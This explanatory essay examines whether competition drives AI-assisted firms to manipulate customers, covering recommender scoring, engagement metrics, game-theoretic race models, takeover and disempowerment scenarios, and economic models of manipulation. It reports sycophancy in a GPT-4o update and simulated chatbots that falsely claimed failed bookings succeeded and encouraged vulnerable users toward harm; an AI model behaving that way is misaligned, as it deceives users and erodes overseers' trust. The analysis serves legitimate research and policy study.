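# Profit, competition and manipulation by firms that use advanced AI

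## How profit, AI and manipulation are connected

Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to recommend products, choose what people see in a feed, answer customers, write advertisements and set prices. A company that lets AI do such work is an AI-assisted firm. Critics claim that competition drives these firms to deploy ever more capable AI for profit, and that the firms will then manipulate customers, markets and public opinion in ways that are hard to oversee. The claim draws on economics, computer science and philosophy, and people who argue about it often mean different things by "manipulate".

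### Four ways to earn money with AI

The oldest way to profit from recommendation algorithms is to sell goods. Amazon launched the first large, widely known online recommendation algorithm in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Both soon found that recommendations drove a substantial share of their purchases or rentals, as Arvind Narayanan recounts in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. The method was crude and simply recommended what other buyers of the same item had also bought. A good recommendation saves the shopper time and earns the shop a sale, but recommending a more expensive item that suits the shopper no better benefits only the shop.

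Facebook, YouTube and TikTok mostly sell their users' attention to advertisers, according to Edelson, Haugen and McCoy, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Video platforms typically charge advertisers per view, which rewards long sessions. Facebook and X more often charge when a user clicks a link or buys something, which rewards activity. The *Judicial Primer on Algorithmic Harms* (2026), written for judges by STRIPED, a public-health programme at Harvard, calls such platforms' feeds "product designs built to maximize time and advertising revenue".

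With a flat monthly subscription, by contrast, a firm earns the same from a customer who uses its chatbot for ten minutes as from one who uses it for ten hours, and the heavy user costs more to serve. The firm needs customers to renew, which gives it a fairly direct reason to make the chatbot useful. It may also have a reason to make the chatbot flatter them, and it has a reason to make cancelling tedious. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists this last practice, known as the "roach motel", among deceptive designs.

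Finally, AI can cut a firm's costs or set its prices. Software that answers customers replaces paid staff, and software that forecasts demand lets a firm change prices by the minute. The people affected are sometimes workers. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) explain in *Online Manipulation* that Uber does best when many drivers are on the road and fares stay low, while drivers do best when drivers are scarce and fares surge. So the app would tell a driver who tried to log off that she was, for example, ten dollars short of $330. The $330 target was arbitrary, and the message exploited people's preoccupation with goals.

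In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. If a platform earns money by ranking angry political posts high in its feed and a town's politics become more hostile as a result, even a neighbour who never opened the app is harmed, and neither the platform nor the advertiser pays for that harm.

### How a recommender system works

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks what each user sees. On a large platform, it first narrows everything it could show to a few hundred candidates. A trained model then predicts whether the user would click on, reply to, share or keep watching each one. The prediction is based mainly on past behaviour, which Narayanan summarises as how similar users engaged with similar posts.

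Next the software folds the predictions into a score. Twitter, now X, was the first major social media platform to publish its formula, and Narayanan sets it out in the same institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* In outline it is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

Each P is the predicted probability of a kind of response, and each w is the weight given to that response. With made-up weights of 1 for a like and 10 for a reply, a holiday photo with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. A provocative opinion with chances of 4% and 3% scores 0.04 + 0.3 = 0.34, so it ranks higher even though it is less likely to be liked. The software sorts the candidates by score, spreads out posts by the same author and inserts advertisements. X released newer code in January 2026, and according to PPC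 Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, it still ranks everything by predicted engagement.

The last step happens outside the software. Engineers change a weight or retrain the model, then run an A/B test, showing the new version to one random group of users and the old version to another. They keep whichever does better on the firm's figures, a process that can select for behaviour nobody designed. Carroll and colleagues warn that repeated retraining and tuning might push a system towards manipulative strategies that produce gains over months, even when the model itself optimises only short-term measures.

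Engagement is measured use of a product, such as clicks, replies, session length and return visits. Engagement optimisation means choosing content or behaviour to increase it. The firm wants revenue over years and the user perhaps wants an evening she won't regret, but neither wants engagement for its own sake. Nobody can work out which single post served either aim, whereas clicks can be measured within seconds, so firms optimise for clicks and hope that this serves both aims.

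Before 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and clickbait thumbnails became ubiquitous. The company then switched to expected watch time, which counts against a video that people abandon after a minute. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy report in their Knight First Amendment Institute paper that YouTube now aims for what it calls "valued watchtime", which combines predicted viewing time with a judgement of how much the user will value the video. This is probably a better measure of what users value than clicks, but YouTube still has to estimate that value.

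### How user feedback shapes a chatbot

A language model is an AI system that is trained on text and produces text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns one into ChatGPT. Engineers first train the model further on ideal answers written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the engineers update the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Before launch, OpenAI gives a small number of users the new version in an A/B test and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and use of the product.

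Firms have good reasons to rely on those ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that user feedback is free, continuous and useful for personalisation, and that optimising for it suits a company that wants more use of its product. But a thumbs-up records how an answer felt at the time. Whether the answer was true or helped the user may become clear only weeks later, or never.

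OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to its GPT-4o model that included, among other changes, an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI launched the update after automated evaluations generally looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like it, although some expert testers found that it "felt" slightly off. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a fuller account, it more tentatively attributed the behavior to several changes acting together, so the episode doesn't prove that the ratings alone were to blame.

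Williams and colleagues isolated the mechanism in simulation by repeatedly retraining a small safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from users played by language models. In one setting, the chatbot's booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Admitting the error brought bad ratings, and after training the model would report that the booking had gone through. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the trained model identified and encouraged them while answering everyone else properly. The cues were strong because the researchers had asked for these users' descriptions to include gullibility or dependence, and they acknowledge that the simulated ratings do not represent real users in every setting. The experiments show that such training can produce targeted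 manipulation, but they do not measure how often it does so in products.

### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Many writers use "persuasion" for any attempt to change a belief or a choice, whether honest or manipulative. This broad sense is useful because many experiments measure only whether people changed their minds. Susser and colleagues reserve the word for honest influence, in which one person offers another reasons or incentives to weigh. They define coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable option. Both are done openly. They define manipulation as steering a decision without the target's awareness, usually by exploiting a weakness in how the target decides.

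Deception, which means causing someone to hold a false belief, is one way to manipulate people. People can also be manipulated with true statements. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who wants to keep you off a flight tells you about real, recent plane crashes.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, accept hiddenness as a good proxy for manipulation but object that guilt trips can be manipulative without being covert. Susser and colleagues reply that a person who recognizes a guilt trip can treat it like any other pressure. If she gives in, either she could not resist, which is coercion, or she acted on bad reasons. But this reply relies heavily on people's awareness of the pressure, and many people keep scrolling through a feed even though they know engineers designed it to hold them.

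Carroll and colleagues examine AI systems that may manipulate people without any human intending it. They use four questions rather than a single definition of manipulation: whether the system has an incentive to change the person, meaning that doing so would raise its reward in training; whether the system has intent; whether the influence is covert; and whether the influence is harmful.

The two accounts disagree about intent. Susser and colleagues hold that someone must intend the influence to be hidden, because manipulation implies a manipulator. This requirement is hard to apply to software. Narayanan, for example, thinks advertisements showing earwax and toenail fungus spread across the web almost certainly because software optimised for clicks, without anyone planning it. Carroll and colleagues therefore define intent without reference to a mind: a system intends a behaviour if one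 can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They are unsure whether manipulation requires even this kind of intent. There is no agreed way to measure it, but without it, one stray output from a system trying things at random could count as manipulation. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that an AI system's intention can be based on its designer's, but grants that this becomes harder once the system acts autonomously.

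Suppose a shopper asks a shop's chatbot for a kettle. A $40 kettle and an $80 kettle would suit her equally well, and the chatbot warmly praises the $80 one. If the shop told it to favour the more expensive kettle and not say why, this looks like manipulation on both accounts, though Susser and colleagues would call it manipulation only if the praise affects her decision, and otherwise a manipulative practice. If the chatbot tells her that the shop earns more on the $80 kettle, or gives her a true and relevant reason to prefer it, that is honest persuasion.

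Now suppose the shop gave the chatbot no instructions but trained it on sales revenue, and the praise emerged from that training. Susser and colleagues would not call this manipulation, because no one has hidden anything on purpose. But they define a manipulative practice by what a reasonable person would foresee, so the shop may still be guilty of one if it should have expected the result. Carroll and colleagues would find an incentive, a covert influence and a harm of $40. To test for intent, they suggest a method that could be applied here by making the cheaper kettle the more profitable one, retraining the chatbot and checking whether it now praises that kettle instead. If it does, the behaviour looks like planning towards revenue.

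An experimenter can observe the chatbot's words and the shopper's choice, but seldom anyone's intentions. The practical definition for testing the claim about AI-assisted firms therefore leaves out intent. Manipulation is influence that works by exploiting a person's errors, weaknesses or ignorance of the influence, rather than by giving reasons or true information. The plane-crash story still counts, because it works through fear and gives people little information about the flight. This definition doesn't settle who deserves the blame.

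### Five links that evidence can test

The claim is a chain, and someone may accept one link and reject the next.

1. Competition makes firms deploy AI sooner, or more widely, than they otherwise would. Economic arguments bear on this, as do surveys of managers, figures on adoption and spending, and the decisions companies take when a rival moves. Decisions weigh more than statements, because "our competitors forced us" is also a convenient excuse.

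2. Profit sometimes rewards manipulation. The word "sometimes" carries the weight, since a firm can also earn money by being useful. Laura Edelson, in *A new framework for understanding algorithmic feeds and how to fix them*, compares feeds with cars, where the best choices for safety are not always the most profitable. Economic models can identify the conditions under which misleading or hooking a customer pays. Simulated markets and studies of pricing algorithms test whether profit-seeking software gets there unprompted, and case reports from companies tell whether real firms did.

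3. AI makes manipulation more effective. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum give the argument in a shorter paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019): data trails expose each person's weak moments, and apps can adjust in real time to exploit them. Against this, the predictions are poor for any one individual. On most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, by Narayanan's account, though he thinks the systems powerful in the aggregate. Only experiments with people can settle how large the effect is, in the laboratory or on live feeds, and they need to separate minds changed by good reasons from minds changed by exploited errors.

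4. Market forces do not correct it. In principle a cheated customer leaves and an honest rival gains. That requires the customer to notice and to have something to compare. Car buyers can look up crash tests, whereas no outsider can collect meaningful data on what feeds do to people, Edelson, Haugen and McCoy argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute paper, and so the ordinary pressure towards safer products is missing. Externalities make matters worse, because the people harmed may not be customers. OpenAI's quick retreat over GPT-4o points the other way, but flattery on that scale was conspicuous, and a slight tilt towards the $80 kettle would not be. The relevant evidence is what customers and firms do after manipulation comes to light, together with models of competition and tests of remedies such as disclosure.

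5. Outsiders cannot see it or stop it. Platforms keep most of their systems private and rarely let researchers study them, Carroll and colleagues observe, since a finding of manipulation would hurt the company. Personalisation adds a legal difficulty: when every customer sees a different message, a court cannot easily ask how a reasonable person would have read it, and the firm itself may be unable to recover what it showed to whom. Published code helps less than one might hope. A reader of Twitter's formula can see the weights but not their effect on anybody. Even direct access may not suffice, for the manipulative models that Williams and colleagues trained often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Audits, leaked documents and court records bear on this link, as do trials in which regulators or researchers try to detect manipulation and restrain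 it.

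## Arguments that competition pushes firms to hand decisions to AI

A shop that wants people to set its prices may no longer be able to afford them once a competitor uses software instead. Several researchers have developed this worry into arguments and scenarios, some ending with firms that routinely mislead their customers and others with an economy that no longer needs people at all. These are not observations. Evidence of whether real firms feel the pressure has to come from adoption figures and from companies' own decisions, such as pauses by AI laboratories.

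### The race between two firms

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. In an invented example, firms A and B sell the same goods and each earn $10 million a year while employees decide on prices and advertisements. Software that makes these decisions costs $3 million a year and lets a firm take $6 million of profit from a rival that lacks it. Each firm that automates also does $4 million of harm to the public, perhaps because its advertisements spread false rumours. The table gives each firm's yearly profit and the effect on the public, in millions of dollars.

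| | B keeps people deciding | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps people deciding | A 10, B 10, public 0 | A 4, B 13, public −4 |
| A automates | A 13, B 4, public −4 | A 7, B 7, public −8 |

If firm B keeps its people, firm A earns 13 by automating and 10 by keeping its own. If B automates, A earns 7 by automating and 4 by not automating. So A earns more by automating either way, and so does B. Both automate and end up with 7 instead of the 10 they started with, because automating only wins customers from the other firm, and neither gains any when both do it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

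Automation can harm the public even when it benefits the firms. Suppose the software also saves each firm $5 million in unsold stock. When both automate, each earns $12 million, so the firms together gain $4 million while the public still loses $8 million. If the harm were only $1 million per firm, the public would lose $2 million and society as a whole would gain. Lower prices would also benefit the public, so a race to automate isn't bad in itself.

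The argument requires three conditions. First, automating must bring a real advantage, here $6 million gained for $3 million spent. Second, the harm must fall on outsiders. A firm that had to pay the $4 million itself would earn $9 million if it were the only one to automate, but $10 million if it kept its people. Third, the firms must have no enforceable agreement. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) splits these into five conditions and applies them to working hours and AI development. It is a preliminary working paper, written with AI assistance, but the underlying game theory is decades old. Dasdan credits Robyn Dawes with the point that such dilemmas persist even when everybody understands the harm.

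Handing decisions to AI may not give a firm an advantage, because human review can be a selling point. A bank might win customers by promising that a person reads every loan application. In the first version of the game, keeping people is worthwhile only if that promise brings in more than $3 million a year. A clinic may well earn that much extra from its patients, but a phone case seller probably wouldn't. Customers also need a way to check the promise, since a bank could make it even if its reviewer approved an application every four seconds without reading it.

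Firms also meet more than once, which gives them a reason to cooperate. Suppose each firm holds back as long as the other does, and automates for good once the other breaks ranks. Holding back earns 10 every year. Breaking ranks earns 13 for one year and 7 ever after. If δ is what a dollar of next year's profit is worth to the firm today, holding back pays when

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 13 + 7δ/(1 − δ), which gives δ ≥ 0.5.

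Few firms discount the future that heavily, so in this simple setting restraint would last, and competition would reward the firms that cooperate. But if the rival needs three years to notice, the threshold rises to about 0.79. According to Dasdan, restraint generally lasts when players are patient, the game has no known end and everyone can see each other's actions. He also cites Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources, which adds small groups, clear boundaries, monitoring and sanctions that grow with the offence.

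Dasdan thinks that competition over productivity and AI fails these tests. That seems too sweeping for every industry, though it is hard for firms to see inside a rival's software. Cooperation between firms can also hurt customers, since the same logic lets sellers keep prices high without an agreement.

### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, illustrated the race with a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Critch and Russell (2023) retold the story with some changes in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI.

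The story begins with competing technology companies selling managers software assistants that read a firm's cash flows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them, and firms automate one department after another, sometimes up to the chief executive. One company builds a version that can write software, including upgrades to the assistant. Firms that insist on human workers fall behind because they can't match their rivals' prices. For a while, life improves in almost every country because goods get cheaper and most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay.

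In Critch and Russell's story, firms reluctant to hand decisions to AI fall behind quickly, but the speed depends on the size of their rivals' advantage. If two firms start at the same size and one grows 5% a year while its automated rival grows 6%, the slower firm will still be 83% of its rival's size after twenty years. If the rival grows 20% a year, the slower firm will be only 7% of its size. A small penalty for keeping people in charge leaves decades to agree on rules, so the story holds only if the penalty is large.

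Next, the automated firms come to prefer trading with one another, because a firm that can close a deal in seconds loses money waiting for a human negotiator. Robotic manufacturers and companies in materials, construction, utilities and freight eventually supply each other with everything they need. Critch calls this closed loop the production web. This step requires much more than the earlier ones. A firm can prefer fast suppliers and still depend on human customers, and robots would have to mine, build and repair nearly everything to close the loop.

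In Critch's version, the firms next find banks too slow and pay each other in digital currencies, which leaves no records that auditors can read. Governments could respond by requiring records. Critch and Russell point to the US Food and Drug Administration, which relies on testing and on strict record-keeping by grocery stores and pharmacies. In another version of Critch's story, governments do demand detailed reports, but some countries demand less and attract the firms, and the stricter countries loosen their rules or lose importance. However, he also cites policy research showing that competition has sometimes pushed standards up, and that its effects are likely to differ between industries. A country with enough customers can also require good records from any firm that wants to sell to them.

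By this stage even worried board members can't tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". An appeasing company would keep people content because it still needed their cooperation, while giving their interests less and less weight in its decisions. This is the closest the story comes to manipulation, but Critch doesn't describe how the firms would mislead anyone.

Competition might lead a board to stop questioning its AI software. The directors might tell the software to stop checking in with them because the meetings slow the company down and rivals have already dropped theirs. Each board might wish that all the others would bring the meetings back. But software that doesn't tell its board something the board would badly want to know is already failing that board, so this explanation requires flawed software as well as a competitive market.

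Liability and reputation should also restrain these firms. Damages would make a firm pay for the harm it causes, which is enough to stop the race in the two-firm game. Critch replies that cheap goods would make a legal case almost impossible, because antitrust policy relies on a consumer welfare standard. This reply is weak because the standard belongs to antitrust law, and a customer who is injured by a product or defrauded by a seller can sue however little she paid.

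The loss of records is a better reply, since a plaintiff has to show whose software did what. Many firms can also cause harm together, with no one clearly to blame, which Critch and Russell call diffusion of responsibility. Their real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from several companies interacted and cut the value of the US stock market by over $1 trillion within minutes. People later stepped in and reversed the damage. The legal problem is easier when one known firm knowingly lets its pursuit of profit harm people, because a court then has a defendant. Critch and Russell put such cases in a separate category, "willful indifference".

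In the story, people understand the danger only once they depend on the firms for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen run short. Critch tells several versions to argue that the order of events hardly matters. Managers or engineers may be automated first, and the firms may bypass slow banks or move to automated ones. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant: if one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the post and comments as tkgilbert, draws the practical lesson that monopolies, regulation and unions explain more than the conduct of any particular firm. This is a useful way to look at a market, but the different versions aren't evidence for the ending, because an author can make them all end the same way.

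### Optimising what firms can measure

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bases his argument in *What failure looks like* (2019) on measurement rather than speed. Suppose someone wants Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob figure out whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because the helper has no quick way to measure whether it worked. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so it speeds up progress on easily measured goals, such as persuading people, more than on goals that are hard to measure, such as helping people find out what is true.

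Christiano writes that companies will deliver value to consumers as measured by profit, but that eventually this will mostly mean "manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft". He also writes that when investors try to use their profits to change the world, their advisers will manipulate them into thinking that they have succeeded.

Several firms can together push a measure too far even when each of them is moderate. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a simple model in which a measure tracks the real goal only up to a threshold a, and raising it beyond a harms the goal. Firm i can raise the measure by αᵢ. Each αᵢ is smaller than a, but their sum is larger. Suppose shoppers read marketing emails until they get more than ten a week, and then filter out all of them. Four shops that each send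 three a week would lose every reader.

Customers leave bad sellers, which should limit these problems by keeping profit close to value. Christiano accepts that for a while people will also recognise such problems, improve the measures and restrict abuses. YouTube made roughly this kind of correction when it switched from clicks to watch time. He expects corrections to fail once the system is too complex for people to follow, because people will then need automated trial and error to make them, and that process will again optimise for something measurable.

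The check is surely stronger for kettles than for pension advice, since a customer may never find out that her adviser steered her badly. Customers also learn. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that software which aggressively exploits people's habits undermines itself, because people change those habits in response. But the paper also notes that companies can update AI systems in days, while new skills, laws and customs take weeks to years. So customers may still be learning to spot one trick when the next arrives.

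Christiano's forecast depends heavily on the word "mostly", and he doesn't estimate how far profit will drift from value, or when. He also expects people to get richer for a while and informed observers to disagree honestly about whether anything is wrong. These expectations may be realistic, but they make it hard to say what near-term observation would count against his forecast.

### Firms and states that no longer need people

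Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. The larger reason, they suggest, is that firms and governments depend on people. Firms need workers, and they need customers, who mostly get their money by working. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of it for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given even autocrats a reason to educate their subjects.

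If AI does the work more cheaply, this dependence weakens. Competition pushes firms to replace people with AI, as in the production web, and Kulveit and colleagues describe further incentives. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Firms that employ people must follow minimum wage and safety rules and pay payroll taxes, but few equivalents apply to AI systems. People who expect software to take over a job stop training for it, which makes the takeover more likely.

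People's deliberate control over firms and the state then weakens too. Strikes put little pressure on a firm that needs no workers, as do boycotts by people who have hardly any money. A state that gets its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens.

The argument also applies to public opinion, because firms that gain by replacing people have an incentive to use their growing wealth to win over voters and politicians. Favourable policies would make these firms wealthier still. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help firms influence people, because it could search for psychological weaknesses more efficiently than today's A/B tests and recommendation algorithms.

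Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition between groups gives people some protection, but only while success depends on people. Beliefs and customs that badly damage a community tend to disappear when that community loses out to others, so competition favours, though imperfectly, practices that keep people healthy and cooperating. A firm that exhausts its staff may lose out to rivals in much the same way. But once AI systems can do the work and spread the ideas, Kulveit and colleagues argue, a firm or a country can flourish while its people do badly.

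The argument depends on how much work AI can take over. Labour's share of income has held up through a century of automation, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI is different because it may compete with people across nearly all mental work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, which left people able to move into more complex ones. Even if AI does replace most labour, people might still live comfortably on income from shares or government payments and lose only their influence over what the economy produces. In a more extreme version of the argument, AI firms outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

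Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In them, society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas Jedlička argues that real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that pressures in one area spill into others, so that a government trying to protect jobs faces firms that lobby against it and sway its voters. This explains how opposition could lose without showing that it must. Jedlička expects social conflict that could reverse the trend or lead to outcomes nobody planned.

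In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano argued that people eventually can't roll the changes back. By then, they have made a collective system far more powerful than themselves, they have no alternative to it, and it could stop them if they tried. Resistance would have to come earlier, while firms still needed workers and customers.

### Whether any AI must have bad goals

Christiano's scenario assumes that people fail at what he calls intent alignment, which roughly means getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. The systems that manipulate consumers pursue a measurable stand-in for what people care about, and they needn't seek power. In the second half of his essay, he adds systems that do seek influence. Training might produce these by accident, since a system that seeks influence has good reason to perform well in training. He says he doesn't know how often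 this would happen.

Critch blames competitive pressure more than any single system, and thinks that better AI goals and weaker pressure are arguably both necessary. But the goals in his story can also do harm. In the version he wrote with Russell, the software learns to pursue profit, size, market share and status by imitating human business leaders, and none of these goals protects people once the firms no longer need them.

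Kulveit and colleagues go further and argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. This view also appears in at least one textbook. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe "systemic" risks that arise without any single AI behaving badly, and they count competition among the things that make every risk worse.

Trivedi and colleagues illustrate this with an invented Friday evening in San Francisco. Three competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' software responds by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, even though every system works as intended. The same businesses could have settled into a better pattern. Trivedi and colleagues stress that most such situations have several stable outcomes, and that a cooperative one lasts only while the participants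 accept it as legitimate.

What might help depends on which side is right. If the danger requires software that disobeys its owners, better training and testing would remove much of it, and firms have their own reasons to pay for both. If obedient software can also create the danger, the race will continue until liability, regulation or an enforceable agreement changes firms' incentives. Manipulation of customers fits the second case better. A chatbot that praises the $80 kettle to raise its owner's revenue is doing what the owner wants, so making it more obedient would not help the shopper.

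## Economic models of when firms gain by misleading or hooking their users

A shop whose chatbot talks a customer into buying an $80 kettle earns more today, but it may lose her if she finds out that the $40 one would have suited her just as well. Whether the shop profits overall depends on how soon she finds out, what she can then do about it, and whether a rival has any reason to tell her. Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models that define such conditions precisely. These models can show what follows from their assumptions, but not how many real firms meet those assumptions.

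### Products that look better than they are

Some products seem better at first than they are. A mobile game may attract new players with appealing graphics and easy early wins, then press them to buy extras. A credit card may offer benefits now and costs later. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025) call this property glossiness in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*. They examine what happens when AI lets a platform detect glossiness and users don't realise that it can.

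Their model has one platform and one user. At each moment the platform offers her one of n products and names a price. A product's quality, θ, is either 1 (good) or 0 (bad), and her benefit is θ minus the price. She can't see θ. She starts with a belief μ, which is the probability she gives to the product being good, and she learns more by using it:

- A good product never produces bad news.
- A bad product without gloss produces bad news at a rate γ, so on average she waits 1/γ to learn the truth.
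- A bad product with gloss produces no bad news until the gloss wears off, which happens at a rate ρ. If time runs in months, ρ = 2 means that gloss lasts half a month on average, and ρ = 0.1 means ten months.

The user knows that a fraction λ of bad products start out glossy, and she takes this into account when a product gives her no trouble. Before AI, the platform knows only what she knows. It charges μ, the most she will pay. It first offers the product she thinks is most likely to be good, and switches to the next one when bad news arrives. Because her beliefs are right on average, she breaks even.

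AI then lets the platform work out which products are glossy for her from the purchases, page visits and reviews of similar people. She doesn't know the platform can do this, so she learns nothing from what it chooses to offer. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that a user who did know could treat any departure from the usual order as a sign of manipulation, and the platform could then no longer use what it knows. The harm therefore depends on her not knowing about the influence, so the platform's conduct counts as manipulation even though she can see every price.

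A platform that knows a product is glossy can expect the user to eventually find out that it is bad and stop paying. Until then, however, she will hear no bad news, and the platform can raise the price as her confidence grows.

The result can be very lopsided, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the user gives each of two products a 60% chance of being good. Half of all bad products are glossy, and gloss never wears off. Bad news about plain bad products arrives at rate 1, and both sides discount the future at rate 1. The platform can see that one product is plain and the other is glossy. The glossy one must be bad, and the plain one is good with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.75.

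If the platform starts with the plain product and switches to the glossy one if bad news arrives, its average discounted revenue is 0.666. The user gains 0.084, because she starts by paying 0.6 for something worth 0.75 on average. If the platform starts with the glossy product, she never discovers the truth, and the price gradually rises from 0.6 towards 0.75. The platform then earns 0.669, all of which is a loss to the user because the product is worthless. The platform therefore chooses the glossy product. Manipulation can do great damage even when, as here, it raises revenue by less than half a percent.

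The general results depend on ρ. When gloss fades fast enough, AI makes users better off, because the platform uses its knowledge to steer them away from products that would soon disappoint them. When gloss lasts long enough, AI makes users worse off. The platform's profit rises in both cases, so an outsider can't infer from rising profit which case applies. The theorems don't establish what happens at speeds in between. By this logic, buyers are at less risk with products whose flaws show quickly, such as a kettle that leaks within a week, than with products whose flaws stay hidden, such as a pension whose fees go unnoticed for twenty years.

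Users can lose more when a platform has more products. Acemoglu and colleagues prove this for cases where gloss is lasting, the user can hardly tell the products apart beforehand, and the platform already has enough of them. The platform then offers a glossy product whenever it has one. If half of all products are bad and half of the bad ones are glossy, the chance of having at least one glossy product is 44% for a platform with two products and 94% for a platform with ten. AI may help platforms both to learn about users and to add products, and both would hurt users.

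Among other simplifications, the model assumes that the platform detects gloss perfectly, though the main results survive some errors. A bigger limitation is that the user faces a single platform. In an earlier version, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), the four economists leave competition between platforms to future work, as well as whether users would eventually catch on. They also call for data on how common such manipulation is. They suggest helping new platforms enter if these can credibly commit to treating data differently, but a model without rivals can't show whether that would work.

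### A well-meaning platform that measures the wrong thing

A platform that wants to make its users happy can still leave them worse off. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) assumes a platform with this goal that sees only what users do. The paper compares it to a party host who notices that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips and kindly refills the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

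They describe the user as two selves. One is impulsive and moves on to the next item without thinking. The other thinks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as her real ones. It decides whether to open the app at all and, when the last item hasn't triggered the impulse, whether to leave. The result depends on four numbers:

- v is the average value of an item to her thoughtful self while she still wants more.
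- W is the value of what she would otherwise do in the time that one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that she still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to continue. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A visit has two parts. While she still wants more, she gains v − W per item, and this part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once she has had enough, the impulse may carry her through another p/(1 − p) items. These give her nothing and cost her W each. Her expected utility from a visit, E[S], and the expected number of items she consumes, E[T], are therefore:

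E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

These formulas hold as long as E[S] isn't negative. A user who expects to lose from a visit stays away, so her utility and her session length are then both zero. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, making the content more moreish has these effects:

| Moreishness p | Session length E[T] | User's utility E[S] |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
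| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 20 | 0 |
| above 10/11 | 0 | 0 |

The platform sees only the middle column, so each change seems to please the user more than the last until she abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may explain why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often a platform's heaviest users.

An A/B test on session length wouldn't reveal the problem. Suppose the platform starts at p = 0 and tries two changes. One adds moreish clips and raises p to 0.5. The other adds variety, so that the user actually wants to see more, and raises q from 0.9 to 10/11. Both lengthen the average session from 10 items to 11, but the clips cut her utility from 10 to 9, while the variety raises it to 11.

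Moreish content isn't always bad for the user, because she may also enjoy it more. Suppose an item's value rises with its moreishness, so that v = 2 + p. As p goes from 0 to 0.68, her utility rises from 10 to about 14.7 and her sessions grow from 10 items to about 12. A platform that keeps lengthening her sessions will reach almost 30 items, where her utility has fallen to zero. Longer sessions therefore accompany higher utility at first and lower utility later, and the platform can't tell from session lengths alone when her utility starts to fall.

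Long sessions can be a misleading sign of value even when users don't act on impulse. Suppose someone wants to fix a tap, and her time is worth 1 per video. Ten videos worth 1.2 each would give her a net gain of 2, while two good videos worth 4 each would give her 6. She acts sensibly in both cases, but a platform that counts videos watched prefers the ten. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it must either be more moreish or hold her interest for longer at a lower value per item. Engagement is a fair measure of benefit to users when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value, which may be true of a site for chess lessons but hardly of a general video feed.

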